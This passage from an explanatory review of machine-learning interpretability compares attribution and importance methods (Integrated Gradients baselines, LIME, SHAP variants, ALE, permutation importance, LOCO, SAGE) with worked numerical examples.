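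*FRInGe* (2026) warns that different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used two baselines to explain a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity. One was a flat line of zeros, meaning no signal. The other was random noise with the mean and variance of real recordings, which removes only the patterns over time. A contribution measured from the flat line can include credit for the presence of a signal, which provides little information about depression.

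The average input may be unlike any real input, even though it seems a natural compromise. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that in data with many variables, the average state of a system often never occurs. The average of many photographs, for example, is roughly a grey rectangle. A network's score for such an input is an extrapolation beyond its training data.

Erion and colleagues introduced expected gradients, which uses real examples as baselines and averages the results. The software repeatedly draws a random example b from the data and a random point on the line from b to x, then averages (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the slope at that point. The contributions add up to the score minus the average score over the data. Black pixels can now get credit because most other images are not black in the same place.

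Averaging attributions over many baselines can give a different result from using the average input as the baseline. If the data in the saturation example are spread evenly from 0 to 2, their average is 1, where the score has already levelled off, so Integrated Gradients with that baseline gives 0. Expected gradients gives 0.25, because half the examples have scores below 1.

Someone still has to decide which examples count as the data, such as all loan applicants or only the approved ones. The averaging also takes more computation. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes a way to avoid relying on a single baseline with less computation.

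### Transformers

Most of these methods date from before transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers. Transformers multiply activations by attention weights that depend on the input. The basic LRP rule covers only weighted sums, so it provides no way to divide credit for a product. DeepLIFT may also work poorly on transformers, since Ancona and colleagues found that its contributions can fail to add up to the difference in score when a network multiplies activations together. Integrated Gradients uses only ordinary gradients, so it runs on a transformer unchanged.

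*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) lists several recent methods for transformers, including AttnLRP, which adds LRP rules for attention, and LibraGrad, which corrects how gradients flow backwards through the network. Other methods repeat old mistakes, according to two papers. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) faults GAE for using only the gradient at the input, as gradient times input does. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) reports significant errors in three transformer methods based on Integrated Gradients.

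Myana and colleagues propose ERIG, a method that works on any network with gradients. At each step from a black baseline to the image, it divides the change in the network's score among the pixels, giving more to those with steep slopes but keeping the shares fairly even. They tested it by revealing pixels in order of attribution and measuring how quickly the classifier's confidence rose. On a transformer called ViT-Base, ERIG and an older method, IDGI, both scored 0.69, compared with 0.54 for Integrated Gradients and 0.37 for SmoothGrad, where higher is better. ERIG's main advantage was its stability, which averaged about 47 times that of the next-best method.

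ERIG gets some of that stability by giving every pixel a positive share at every step, including pixels that the classifier ignores. Suppose the score equals x₁, so x₂ has no effect on it. When x₁ and x₂ both go from 0 to 1, ERIG with its recommended setting attributes 0.58 to x₁ and 0.42 to x₂. These values satisfy completeness but violate sensitivity (b). ERIG seems useful for ranking pixels, but its values are not contributions in the usual sense.

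### Why the methods disagree

Koenen and Wright think gradient-based methods disagree largely because they measure different things. They sorted the methods into four groups. In the simulation described earlier, where the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, they trained a ReLU network on 2,000 cases and explained its predictions for 1,000 new ones. X₂ is useful for comparing the groups because its effect is linear but its mean is 2 instead of 0. The table shows what each group would give for X₂ if the network had learned the formula perfectly.

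| Group | Methods | Average | When X₂ = 2 | When X₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient times input, basic LRP | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reference-based, baseline 0 | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reference-based, baseline at the mean | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley-based | Expected gradients, DeepSHAP (DeepLIFT averaged over baselines) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

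The real network's attributions closely followed this pattern. Someone who looked only at a case with X₂ = 2 could conclude that the feature mattered a lot or not at all, depending on the method.

In further simulations with 12 features, Koenen and Wright measured how well each method's attributions correlated with the true contributions. The gradient and SmoothGrad did badly, with correlations for numerical features scattered around zero. This is expected for linear effects, because their slope is the same for every input. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the mean as a baseline did well, as did the Shapley-based methods. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but worse on nonlinear ones. For the term X₃² at X₃ = 1.5, for example, it would give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, twice the true contribution of 2.25.

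The results were quite different when the task was to separate the relevant half of 20 features from the irrelevant half. The gradient was almost perfect for linear effects. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were clearly weaker, partly because contributions shrink near the baseline. The Shapley-based methods were the most reliable of the rest, and beat the gradient on nonlinear effects when there was plenty of training data.

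In Erion and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, the plain gradient was also nearly useless for telling which features pushed the output up, but fairly good at finding the features that mattered. In one test that depended on the signs of the attributions, expected gradients scored 3.73, Integrated Gradients 3.67, the gradient 0.10 and random numbers 0.03. In the matching test that ignored the signs, expected gradients and Integrated Gradients both scored 0.91, the gradient 0.84 and random numbers 0.59.

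Koenen and Wright also found that, after they put the features on a common scale, the attributions from most methods other than plain gradients rose and fell together from case to case. The methods could still rank features differently within a single case because their baselines differed. This supports the view that much of the disagreement between methods arises without any of them being wrong.

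All of these simulations by Koenen and Wright were regressions, in which the network predicts a number instead of a class. They argue that this hardly matters, because people usually apply the methods to a classifier's scores before the final step that turns them into probabilities. The simulated features also did not interact, which they acknowledge and which is a more serious limitation. When effects add up, a feature's contribution from a given baseline is the same along every path, so accurate methods with the same baseline must give the same attributions. Features do interact in real classifiers, and then two methods can give different attributions even with the same baseline, as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do for min(x₁, x₂).

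## What do LIME and Shapley values measure?

Gradients are useless for a random forest because its score stays flat until a feature crosses a split, then jumps. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP avoid this problem by using only the classifier's scores on chosen inputs. LIME fits a slope to the scores around an input, so it measures a kind of sensitivity, while SHAP computes contributions.

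### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME for a text or image divided into words or patches that the software can switch off. To explain one input, it goes through four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of words deleted or patches greyed out.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score for the class in question.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets. The closest copies count most.
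4. Pick a small number of features with Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and fit a linear model to the weighted scores using only those features.

The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution. If the word "free" has a coefficient of 0.3 in the explanation of an email's spam score, then among copies close to the email, those that keep the word score about 0.3 higher than similar ones without it. The running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the classifier. With 5,000 copies, a laptop in 2016 could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds, but explaining one from a large image network took about 10 minutes.

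The result depends heavily on the width. In the saturation example from the previous section, the score rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1 and then stays level. Suppose we fit a line around x = 2, and the weighted copies follow a normal distribution. The fitted slope is the average slope over the copies. It is 0.02 if their standard deviation is 0.5, 0.16 if it is 1 (the same as SmoothGrad's result), and 0.31 if it is 2. Each slope is correct for its own neighbourhood, and the user cannot determine from the classifier which neighbourhood to choose.

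A straight line may also fit the scores badly, even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can measure the fit on the altered copies and show it alongside the coefficients.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the game-theory rule behind SHAP in 1953. The rule starts from a value function v, which gives the payoff v(S) that any set S of players could earn without the others. The players join one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for the rise in the payoff when they join. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders:

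φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of players without player i. The first bracket is the share of the n! possible orders of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds to S.

In SHAP, the players are features, and v(S) is the expected score if we know only the features in S. This is the average score when S is empty and the classifier's actual score for the input when S contains every feature.

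Suppose a classifier computes x₁ AND x₂, so its score is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. The features are independent and each is 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the expected scores are:

| Known features | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

If x₁ comes first, it raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.5 and is credited with 0.25. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.5 to 1 and gets 0.5. Its Shapley value is the average of these two credits, 0.375, and x₂ has the same value. The two values add up to 0.75, the difference between the score of 1 and the average score of 0.25.

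LIME gives different numbers for the same function. If switching a feature off sets it to 0, and all four combinations have equal weight, each coefficient is 0.5. As we narrow the neighbourhood, the copy with both features off loses its weight and the coefficients approach 1. That is the right answer for somebody who wants to know what happens if one of the features changes to 0, because the score then falls by 1. Like other contributions, the Shapley value of 0.375 does not predict the result of that change. (A later section covers a theorem about this limitation.)

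Integrated Gradients moves all the features together, whereas Shapley's method switches them one at a time. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, and the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explain in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that if we cut each feature's move into many tiny steps and treat every step as a separate player, the Shapley values approach those of Integrated Gradients.

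### What the axioms guarantee

For a given value function, the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies versions of four axioms from the previous section: completeness, symmetry, linearity, and a share of zero for any player who never adds anything.

Lundberg and Lee emphasise another property, consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set, the feature's contribution must not fall. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show that an older method for decision trees violates this property. In their example, a tree gives a disease risk of 80 to patients with both fever and a cough and 0 to everybody else. This is the AND function multiplied by 80, so SHAP gives each symptom 0.375 × 80 = 30. When they asked 34 people online to divide the credit, an equal split was the most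 popular answer. The older method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in average risk, which gives the fever 20 and the cough 40.

A second tree adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough. Coughs now matter more, so the training program splits on them first. The older method then lowers the cough's contribution from 40 to 25, while SHAP raises it from 30 to 35.

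Lundberg and Lee argued that consistency, completeness and zero credit for missing features are enough to single out the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample. Adding the features in one fixed order, instead of averaging over orders, also satisfies all three properties. But for x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), when each feature is rarely 1, this method gives the last feature nearly all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each feature a third. The mistake is easy to repair by also requiring equal shares for interchangeable features, which rules out the fixed-order method.

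Their more serious objection is that the axioms describe the value function, while people want guarantees about the classifier. A feature that the classifier ignores gets an attribution of zero only if it adds nothing to the expected score, and whether it does depends on how we define the expectation.

### Marginal and conditional removal

To compute an expected score, we need values for the features we are pretending not to know. Marginal removal takes them from random rows of the data, ignoring the values of the known features, while conditional removal uses only cases that match those values. If we know that an applicant is 20 years old, marginal removal might give them 30 years of work experience, while conditional removal would give them a year or two. Some papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational". Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree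 only when the features are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example to show the difference. The model's score is simply x₁. A second feature, x₂, always has the same value as x₁, but the model ignores it. Each value, 0 or 1, occurs half the time. For the input (1, 1):

| Known features | Marginal expected score | Conditional expected score |
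|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Contribution of x₁** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Contribution of x₂** | 0 | 0.25 |

The versions differ only when we know x₂ alone. Marginal removal then draws x₁ at random, while conditional removal sets x₁ to 1, because the value of x₂ implies it. Conditional removal therefore gives x₂ half the credit for a score it doesn't affect.

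Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal, but used marginal removal as an approximation because it is much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think marginal removal is the correct definition. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, so we should find the effect of one input by setting it by hand and leaving the others alone. Setting x₂ to 1 by hand does not change x₁. This argument is only about causes inside the computer, and needs no assumptions about causes in the world. They wrote the paper partly to stop people from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

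Conditional removal is also hard to estimate. The obvious way is to average the scores of all training examples that match the known features, but with continuous features the only match may be the input itself. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that every feature then gets the same contribution, whatever the model does. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional version gave nonzero contributions to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten contributions identical. Accepting near matches helps, but the results then depend on how near a match has to be.

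### The problem of unrealistic inputs

The case against marginal removal is that it runs the classifier on inputs that could never occur, such as the 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. The training data contained no such people, so the classifier's scores for them may be arbitrary, but the average still includes those scores.

For the twin features, the functions x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ give the same score on every input that can occur, so nobody could tell them apart by testing on real data. Yet the two features' marginal contributions at (1, 1) are 0.5 and 0 for the first function, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 each for the third. The conditional contributions are 0.25 each for all three functions. Somebody who cares only about the classifier's behaviour on real inputs could fairly say that the marginal contributions differ where the functions don't. But the functions would no longer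 always agree if the two features stopped being equal, for example because an applicant learned to change x₂ without changing x₁.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, take the first view. They would allow only explanations built from unmodified data, which rules out LIME and the usual versions of SHAP, and they see little practical use in knowing how a classifier behaves on other data. Their method, DFAX, compares how common a feature's value is among inputs the classifier put in the same class with how common it is among all the others. It needs only the classifier's existing predictions. But in the twin case, the data columns for x₁ and x₂ are identical, so DFAX would give both features the same score and can't show which one the classifier uses.

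Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a different version of marginal removal, Baseline Shapley, which replaces unknown features with their values in a single baseline input. Users can choose the baseline to control which features can get credit. If the baseline for a rejected loan applicant has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. But Baseline Shapley may involve inputs that are just as unrealistic, such as a photograph with half its pixels set to black.

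### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the marginal and conditional versions suit different purposes. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from four features of people in a US health survey, leaving out body mass index (BMI). The marginal version gave BMI no credit. The conditional version gave it some, because BMI is correlated with waist measurement and other features that the model used. The conditional result could mislead a reader into thinking that the model uses BMI, but it could also alert an auditor to a model that depends on a forbidden feature through its substitutes. Chen and colleagues note that a simple check of the correlations would do the same.

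Chen and colleagues then tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by contribution and reset up to ten of them, in that order, to the average. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal contribution is exactly how much the score falls when we reset that feature to its average. The result does confirm that the conditional ranking is a poor guide for an applicant who wants a lower score from this particular model.

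The second task used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional version found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to the genes the Lasso had left out. But Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by keeping the marginal version and switching the model to elastic net, a type of regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Biologists may therefore get better results by changing the model than by changing the explanation method.

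A third option, the causal version, requires a complete diagram of what causes what, which people rarely have. Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, imagines a gene that makes people more likely to smoke, and a model that predicts cancer from smoking alone. The marginal version gives all the credit to smoking, while a causal version divides it between smoking and the gene and gives none to chest pain, which the cancer causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that if two features in a linear model are correlated only because of a common cause, the causal and marginal versions give the same answer.

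The marginal version seems the better default for explaining a classifier, because a nonzero marginal contribution proves that the score depends on the feature for at least some inputs, which a nonzero conditional contribution does not. Chen and colleagues also recommend the marginal version for most uses of this kind. When features are strongly correlated, though, it is worth checking how unrealistic the invented inputs are before trusting the results.

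### How KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP compute the values

The number of sets doubles with every extra feature. According to the notes for the R package kernelshap (ModelOriented, 2025), an exact marginal calculation takes (2ᵖ − 2) × N runs of the model, for p features and N rows of background data. With 200 rows, that is about 204,000 runs for 10 features and 210 million for 20. The notes advise against exact calculation for more than 10 features.

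KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP itself, needs far fewer runs. They found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if we replace its closeness weights. A copy with s of its M features switched on must get the weight

(M − 1) / [(M choose s) × s × (M − s)]

where "M choose s" is the number of sets of that size. With 10 features, a copy with one feature on gets 70 times the weight of a copy with five on. When all or none of the features are on, the weight is infinite, which forces the fitted model to match the actual score and the average score exactly. KernelSHAP runs the classifier on a random sample of the sets and solves the regression for all the features at once. Like LIME, it can therefore give slightly different answers each time.

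The R package also offers a simpler method, which switches the features off one by one in a random order, then switches them back on one by one. Doing this once gives exact Shapley values for any model in which features interact only in pairs.

TreeSHAP is exact and fast, but works only for decision trees and sums of trees. It goes down each tree once, tracking what proportion of the sets of features of each size would reach each branch, so it doesn't have to handle each set separately. With M features and trees of depth D, this replaces a factor of 2ᴹ in the running time with D². Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

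The original TreeSHAP doesn't use background data. When it reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. This partly accounts for dependence between features, but is not the same as conditional removal. The SHAP software offers both this "path-dependent" version and a marginal one, for which its documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows. By default, it uses the marginal version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Two people can therefore get different attributions for the same prediction without knowing they used different methods.

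### Faster and more accurate estimates

Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 has gone into computing the same quantities more efficiently. Leverage SHAP, a method by Musco and Witter, changes which sets KernelSHAP samples. With 10 features, KernelSHAP picks sets of one feature almost three times as often as sets of five, while Leverage SHAP samples every size equally often. This sampling comes with a mathematical guarantee of accuracy, and *PolySHAP* (2026) reports that it gives better estimates. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses similar weights in a different method for estimating Shapley values. It is meant only to rank the features, so its results need not add up to the gap in the score.

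PolySHAP also adds products of features to KernelSHAP's linear model, so that the regression can fit interactions instead of treating them as noise. With every set included, it gives the same Shapley values as KernelSHAP. But the regression can be large, with more than 5,000 terms for 100 features and all their pairs. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) points out that solution time grows with the square of the number of terms, and fits only terms of odd order. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) combines regression with random sampling, which reduces the large errors that sampling alone can produce.

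For trees, the marginal version was slow to compute because the SHAP package compares every input with every background row. Explaining 100,000 predictions against 1,000 rows takes 100 million comparisons. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) introduced WOODELF, which processes the two datasets separately, so its running time grows with the sum of their sizes rather than the product. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) extends this to deeper trees. Speed is therefore no longer much of a reason to choose the path-dependent version.

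### Probabilities or log-odds

SHAP can explain either a probability or its log-odds, and the choice can change which feature ranks first. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a treatment will work. A patient with neither of two independent conditions, A and B, has log-odds of 0, or a 50% chance. Condition A affects 20% of patients and lowers the log-odds by 5. Condition B affects 50% of patients and lowers the log-odds by 1.6.

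For a patient with neither condition, the absence of A contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the log-odds, and the absence of B contributes 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. If we explain the probability instead, the absence of A contributes 8 percentage points and the absence of B contributes 15. Condition A reduces the probability almost to zero, but a probability can't fall below zero, so A's large effect on the log-odds counts for less.

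According to the SHAP documentation, the software by default explains the log-odds for a two-class XGBoost classifier and the probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. The default SHAP values from these two models are therefore in different units and can't be compared directly. Probabilities are easier for most readers to understand. Log-odds suit models that add up effects on that scale, because explaining such a model's probabilities creates interactions that its formula doesn't contain.

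### Interactions

A single number per feature can't show whether two features work separately or only together. In the AND example, each feature gets 0.375, but so would each feature in a model that simply added 0.375 for each. Lundberg and colleagues therefore proposed SHAP interaction values, which separate the joint effect of a pair from the features' individual effects. For two features the joint effect is

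v(both) − v(x₁) − v(x₂) + v(none) = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25

Each feature gets half of this interaction, 0.125, which leaves 0.25 as its "main effect". In the additive model the interaction would be zero. With more features, the calculation averages the joint effect over all the sets of other features that the pair could join.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) applies SHAP interaction values to a model of mortality trained on 14,407 people in the United States. Ordinary SHAP values showed that being male always raised the predicted risk. The interaction values for sex and age showed that the gap between men and women was widest at about 60, which the researchers think may reflect heart disease in men.

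Interactions can also involve three or more features, and there are several ways to divide the credit for them. *TT-FSI* (2026) speeds up one of these, Faithful Shapley Interaction, which chooses the values that best approximate the model's scores. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) computes interactions of any size for the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, and WOODELF computes pairwise interactions for the marginal version. For other models, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduced ProxySHAP. *CUBE* (2025) describes it as training a set of trees to imitate the model, computing the trees' interactions exactly, and correcting for the differences between the trees and the model. The Python package shapiq reports attributions and interactions for trees, and can use WOODELF for large jobs.

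These methods give more information, but their output is harder to read. A model with 30 features has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so a reader still needs some way to choose which interactions to look at.

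## How are effect and importance measured over a whole dataset?

A bank with 10,000 applicants can't read an attribution for each one. It can see a feature's effect across all of them by plotting the score against the feature, and the feature's importance by measuring how much worse the model predicts without it.

### Effect curves

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve describes one case. For income, we take one applicant, change their income step by step, leave their other features alone, and plot the score. For case i,

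ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, cᵢ)

where f is the score, x is the value we give the feature, and cᵢ stands for the case's other features. A partial dependence plot (PDP) averages the ICE curves of all N cases:

PD(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(x, cᵢ)

Like marginal removal, both curves can involve inputs that never occur. For example, the PDP's value at an income of 200,000 is the average score when every applicant, including the unemployed, is assigned that income.

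Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoids most of this by moving each case only a short way. We cut the feature's range into bins. For each case in a bin, we compute the score at the bin's upper edge minus the score at its lower edge. We then average these differences within each bin and add up the averages from left to right:

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)]

The first sum runs over the bins up to the one containing x, and the second runs over the nₖ cases in bin k, which lies between zₖ₋₁ and zₖ.

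Suppose the score is x₁x₂, and the two features are always equal and vary evenly between 0 and 1. On real inputs, the score is x₁². The PDP for x₁ is the straight line x₁/2, because it combines each value of x₁ with every value of x₂. With narrow bins, the ALE curve is x₁²/2, which rises slowly at first and then faster, as the real score does. The ALE curves of the two features add up to x₁².

The user has to choose the number of bins. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant called RHALE that chooses bins of different widths automatically.

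### When the average is flat

Suppose a model predicts recovery from a disease. In its predictions, a drug helps the half of patients who have a certain gene variant and harms the rest.

| Predicted chance of recovery | 0 mg | 5 mg | 10 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the variant | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Patients without it | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Average of all patients (the PDP) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

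The dose changes every patient's chances by 80 percentage points, yet the PDP is a flat line, which suggests that the dose doesn't matter. ALE solves the problem of unrealistic inputs, but it still averages effects across patients. If the dose is independent of the variant, the rises and falls cancel out in every bin, so the ALE curve is flat too.

Plotting the ICE curves together with the PDP reveals the problem, since here they form an X. Finding which other feature separates the two groups is harder. Effector, a Python package by Gkolemis and colleagues, looks for simple rules that split the data into groups with similar curves. They tried it on a model of bicycle rentals. The average curve had sharp peaks at about 7:30 and 17:00, when people commute. Effector separated weekdays from weekends, and the weekend curve had a single peak between about 13:00 and 16:00. Someone who relied on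 the average curve would wrongly conclude that the model predicts a rush on Sunday mornings.

### Permutation importance

The flat curve does not justify removing the dose from the recovery model. Suppose half of each group took 0 mg, the other half took 10 mg, and the model's probabilities are correct. If the model always predicts the more likely outcome, it is right for 90% of patients. When we shuffle the doses among the patients, half of them are assigned a dose they didn't take, and the model is right about only 10% of those. Its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, so the dose has an importance of 40 percentage points even though its average effect is zero.

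This is permutation importance, the method Breiman used on the Congress votes. It works for any model and any measure of error:

1. Measure the model's error on a set of labelled cases.
2. Shuffle one feature's column, leaving the labels and the other columns in place.
3. Run the same model on the shuffled data and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.
5. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

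The cases in step 1 can be the training data or new test data. A model might memorise an outcome for every customer number in the training data, even though the outcomes are coin tosses. It would always be right on the training data, and shuffling the customer numbers would lower its accuracy to 50%. On new customers, its accuracy would be 50% with or without shuffling. The importance of the customer number would therefore be 50 percentage points on the training data and zero on the test data. Measuring importance on the training data shows which features the model used to fit the cases it had seen, which helps to detect memorisation. Finding the features that help it predict new cases requires test data.

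*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which presents an R package, distinguishes three things an importance score can describe. The first is a single finished model, such as one a bank already uses and needs to audit. The second is a training method, and scoring it requires training many models on different samples of the data. The third is the real relationship between the features and the label, which is usually what scientists want. Nobody can observe that relationship directly, so researchers use the best model they can build as a substitute.

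### Shuffling features that depend on each other

Shuffling a column also breaks its connection with the other columns. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. To measure the importance of pregnancy, the method makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. (Zhou joined them for the journal version of 2021, *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.)

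They tested how much this matters on simulated data. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Every feature had the same range, so a larger weight meant a more important feature. In each of 50 simulations, they trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear model on 2,000 cases.

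When all the features were independent, the three types of model agreed on the correct order. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the networks ranked them above features 3, 4 and 5, even though all five had the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still gave the correct order, partly because the true relationship was linear. The networks' ICE curves were far from the true straight lines.

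More data only partly solved the problem. In another version, features 1 and 2 had weights of 0.8 and should have ranked below features 3 to 5. Adding cases eliminated the error when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the two features still ranked too high with 5,000 cases.

To find the cause, Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 cases with two strongly correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome. If we plot the cases in a square, they lie along the diagonal, where both features are low or both are high. Shuffling scatters them over the whole square, including two corners with almost no training data. In those corners, each tree's prediction comes from training cases at one end of the diagonal or the other, and the irrelevant feature helps determine which end. Changing that feature can therefore change the prediction a lot.

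The importance scores describe the forest accurately, since its predictions do change in those regions. But they are a poor guide to how the forest treats cases that can occur, and an even worse guide to which features matter in reality.

### Alternatives to plain shuffling

Conditional permutation replaces a feature's value only with values that are plausible given the other features, so a man's pregnancy status stays at "no". For numerical features, one way is to predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this can still produce impossible values. In their example, two features that range from 0 to 1 have a correlation of 0.95, and some of the new values fall below 0 or above 1. They therefore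 convert each feature to a normal distribution first, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert the results back. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the features has a particular form, called a Gaussian copula, which real data may not have.

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) trains a new model without the feature and measures how much the error rises. It never tests a model on an impossible input, but it requires training one extra model per feature.

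SAGE applies Shapley's formula to the reduction in error. The value of a set of features S is

v(S) = error of the average prediction − error of the prediction from S alone

Like SHAP, SAGE has a marginal and a conditional version.

Burk and colleagues use an example with four features that shows how much these measures can differ. The outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.8, and x₃ and x₄ are independent of everything else. If every feature has a variance of 1 and the model has learned the formula perfectly, the importance scores in squared error are:

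| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 2.88 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| LOCO | 1.44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, marginal | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 2.72 | 1.28 | 1 | 0 |

The conditional permutation score for x₁ is lower than the ordinary one because x₂ predicts 64% of the variance of x₁. Conditional permutation scrambles only the other 36%, so the score is 36% of 8, or 2.88. LOCO gives half of that, because a retrained model replaces x₁ with the best prediction from x₂, while conditional permutation replaces it with a random draw, which adds an equal amount of error. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves that for squared error and the best possible model, conditional permutation gives exactly twice the LOCO score. The two methods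 should therefore rank features in the same order, although many researchers have treated them as incomparable.

The correlation can change which feature ranks first. If it were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the LOCO score for x₁ would fall to 0.76, below the score for x₃, even though x₁ has twice the weight. This ranking suits a company that wants to stop paying for one of the measurements, but not someone who wants to know what the current model depends on.

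When Burk and colleagues trained a random forest on such data, ordinary permutation gave scores of 6.67 for x₁, 0.15 for x₂ and 1.82 for x₃. The score for x₂ should have been zero. It was only about 2% of the score for x₁, so the problem that Hooker and Mentch describe was small here.

### Should an unused feature get credit?

In the table, conditional SAGE ranks x₂ above x₃, although the model uses x₃ and ignores x₂. Adding x₂ before x₁ reduces the error by 64% of 4, or 2.56, because x₂ predicts x₁ well. Adding it after x₁ doesn't reduce the error at all, so its average contribution is 1.28.

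Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. They propose that any importance measure should give a feature a score of zero if and only if it adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide. Conditional SAGE fails this test. Under standard assumptions, the other four measures in the table pass it when the model is the best possible one. These include ordinary permutation importance, so its problems with correlated features come from imperfect models and not from its definition. In a simulation with ten correlated features and 5,000 cases, the measures that passed the test in theory also gave an irrelevant feature a score of about zero. Conditional SAGE and measures of how well each feature predicts by itself did not.

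The original SAGE paper, *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, acknowledges that an unused feature can get credit and says this may sometimes be desirable. It also points out that if two useful features are perfect copies of each other, LOCO gives both zero, because removing either one doesn't make the predictions worse. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, but near-copies still get scores close to zero. A hospital with two useful but almost identical blood tests could wrongly conclude from the LOCO scores that neither is useful.

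Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) also reject the idea that crediting a substitute feature is an error. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, they recommend Shapley-based importance when several correlated features measure the same underlying thing and people want to divide the credit among them.

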